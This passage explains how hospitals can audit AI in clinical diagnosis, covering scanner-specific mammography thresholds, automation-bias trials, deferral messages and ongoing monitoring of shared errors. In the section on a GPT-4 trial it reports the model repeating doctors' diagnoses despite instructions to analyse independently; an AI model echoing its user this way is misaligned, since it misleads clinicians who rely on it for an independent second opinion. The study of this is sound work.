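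Two scanners in one screening programme can need different AI cut-offs. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared one AI's results on mammograms from three kinds of machine. With a separate cut-off for each machine, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms, while cancer detection stayed the same or improved. In the Stockholm screening trial, nearly all the mammograms that favoured the doctors were false alarms by the AI. If that also holds here, setting a cut-off for each machine would remove almost a third of the cases favouring doctors, with no change in the doctors' own performance.

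A hospital can measure both effects cheaply by running the AI in the background for a few weeks before anyone sees its results. It can track the share of cases the AI flags without a reference standard, so an unexpected jump after a new scanner arrives is an early warning. That share can't show whether the AI has started to miss more disease, which takes longer to find out.

### When the doctor changes

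Doctors who seem alike when the AI is right can respond very differently when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
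|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were within three percentage points of one another in accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced. An audit that used senior radiologists would therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors junior staff would catch. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a good product would be. The radiologists might have trusted a more accurate AI more, or caught fewer of its errors because errors were rare.

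Experience didn't predict who would benefit from AI help in the experiment with 227 radiologists, but that result is an average over cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

### When the doctor knows why the case has arrived

Deferral simulations usually assume that people judge the cases sent to them as they did when they saw every case. The fact-checking experiment offers a way to test this. Suppose the AI classifies a statement as true whenever it gives it more than a 58% chance of being true, and sends the rest to people without showing its score. In the full database, 65.4% of the statements are true, but the share is lower among those sent to people. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people will be right on 61.2% of these if they judge them as before, and on 65.3% if they know about the new mix and adjust.

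A second experiment with 2,000 participants supported the idea that people adjust. In one part, each statement belonged to one of three groups, and the AI showed participants only the average chance that a statement in that group was true.

| Average chance of being true | Accuracy predicted if people don't adjust | Accuracy predicted if they do | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 61% | 73% | 73% |
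| 81% | 74% | 79% | 78% |

For the uncertain group, with an average of 57%, both methods predicted 64%, and the result was consistent with that. Knowing the mix therefore helped most when it was very different from the usual one. The equivalent in a hospital would be to tell radiologists how common the disease is among the X-rays the AI sends them. The participants were members of the public who were paid for accuracy, so doctors may respond less, or differently.

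Clinicians responded differently to a message that contained no numbers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. They asked the clinicians to decide whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and six with it. For half of the clinicians, the AI replaced its wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

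On the decisions the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong prediction. Deferral, which withheld the AI's prediction, recovered some of the loss, but it also made the clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated than when they had no AI. This effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their work. They may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had all ticked a box to confirm that it was not.

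Because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to hide, deferral in the study was nearly perfect. A real system would also hide many right predictions and show some wrong ones. In acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one, so a hospital could make fewer but more harmful errors. The wording of the message matters in other fields too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using wildlife conservation data, found that people's accuracy depended on whether they knew the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction.

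### When one side sees the other's answer

The audit measures the clinician and the model separately, but in daily use each may influence the other. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of working with a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with doctors. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases. Some saw the model's answer first, while the others wrote their own answers, pasted them into the model and then read its response. The model had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer.

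It often failed to do so. In a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when it answered second and 3% (one of 29) when it answered first. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), explains that the 3% came from a comparison with diagnoses from doctors whose answers the model had never seen. It is therefore roughly the overlap that separate work would produce. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% when the model answered second and 24% when it answered first.

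The sample is small, the researchers chose the analysis after noticing the pattern, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But a gap between 14 and one out of 29 is very unlikely to be chance. When a model repeats a wrong list from the doctor, the doctor loses the warning that a disagreement would give.

The model still helped doctors even though it repeated their ideas. Doctors scored 75% on their own, 82% when the model answered second, and 85% when it answered first. The last two scores were too close to distinguish. After reading the model's second opinion, doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The model may have helped by adding diagnoses to the doctor's list, since it gave five and the doctors gave three.

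Having the model answer first keeps the doctor from influencing it, but its answer may still influence the doctor. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases.

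The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and were 18 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first (10.0 to 26.6). These averages include three cases with good advice, so if all the harm came from the other three, the losses on those were about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so a minority probably avoided the harm by not consulting it. Because every doctor could consult ChatGPT, the trial compares good advice with bad and doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone.

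When clinicians follow wrong advice from the model, model-only errors become shared ones. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from 62% to 50%, so clinicians got wrong about a fifth of the decisions they would otherwise have got right. At that rate, about 12 of the 60 model-only errors in the audit example would become shared, and the double-fault rate would rise from 1.5% to 2.7%. The hospital could still gain overall, because the model would also correct some of the 80 clinician-only errors. To find out, Amoei and colleagues recommend a second audit in which the clinicians use the model.

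### Keeping the measurement up to date

After the hospital adopts a model, Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before they see the model's answer. This keeps the clinician's answer independent and gives the hospital a pair of answers for each patient, so it can keep auditing without asking anyone to diagnose a case twice. The hospital would regularly check a sample of cases for a rising double-fault rate and a fall in the number of clinician errors that the model catches. It would also have to run a new audit after any major update to the model.

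Regular samples can reliably detect only large changes. Suppose the double-fault rate is 1.5% and the hospital checks 500 cases every three months. It would expect seven or eight shared errors each time, and an alarm at 13 or more would go off by chance in about 4% of the checks. If the rate doubled, the alarm would go off in 73% of the checks. If it rose by a third, to 2%, the alarm would go off in only 21%, and the hospital might take a year or more to notice.

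A hospital could stretch its budget by checking every case on which the clinician and the model disagree, but only a sample of those on which they agree. For open-ended diagnoses, this would find most cases that both get wrong, since two wrong answers usually differ. This method works only if the model hasn't seen the clinician's answer. Otherwise, the model may copy the clinician's mistakes, and those errors would be among the cases on which they agree, where the hospital checks only a sample.
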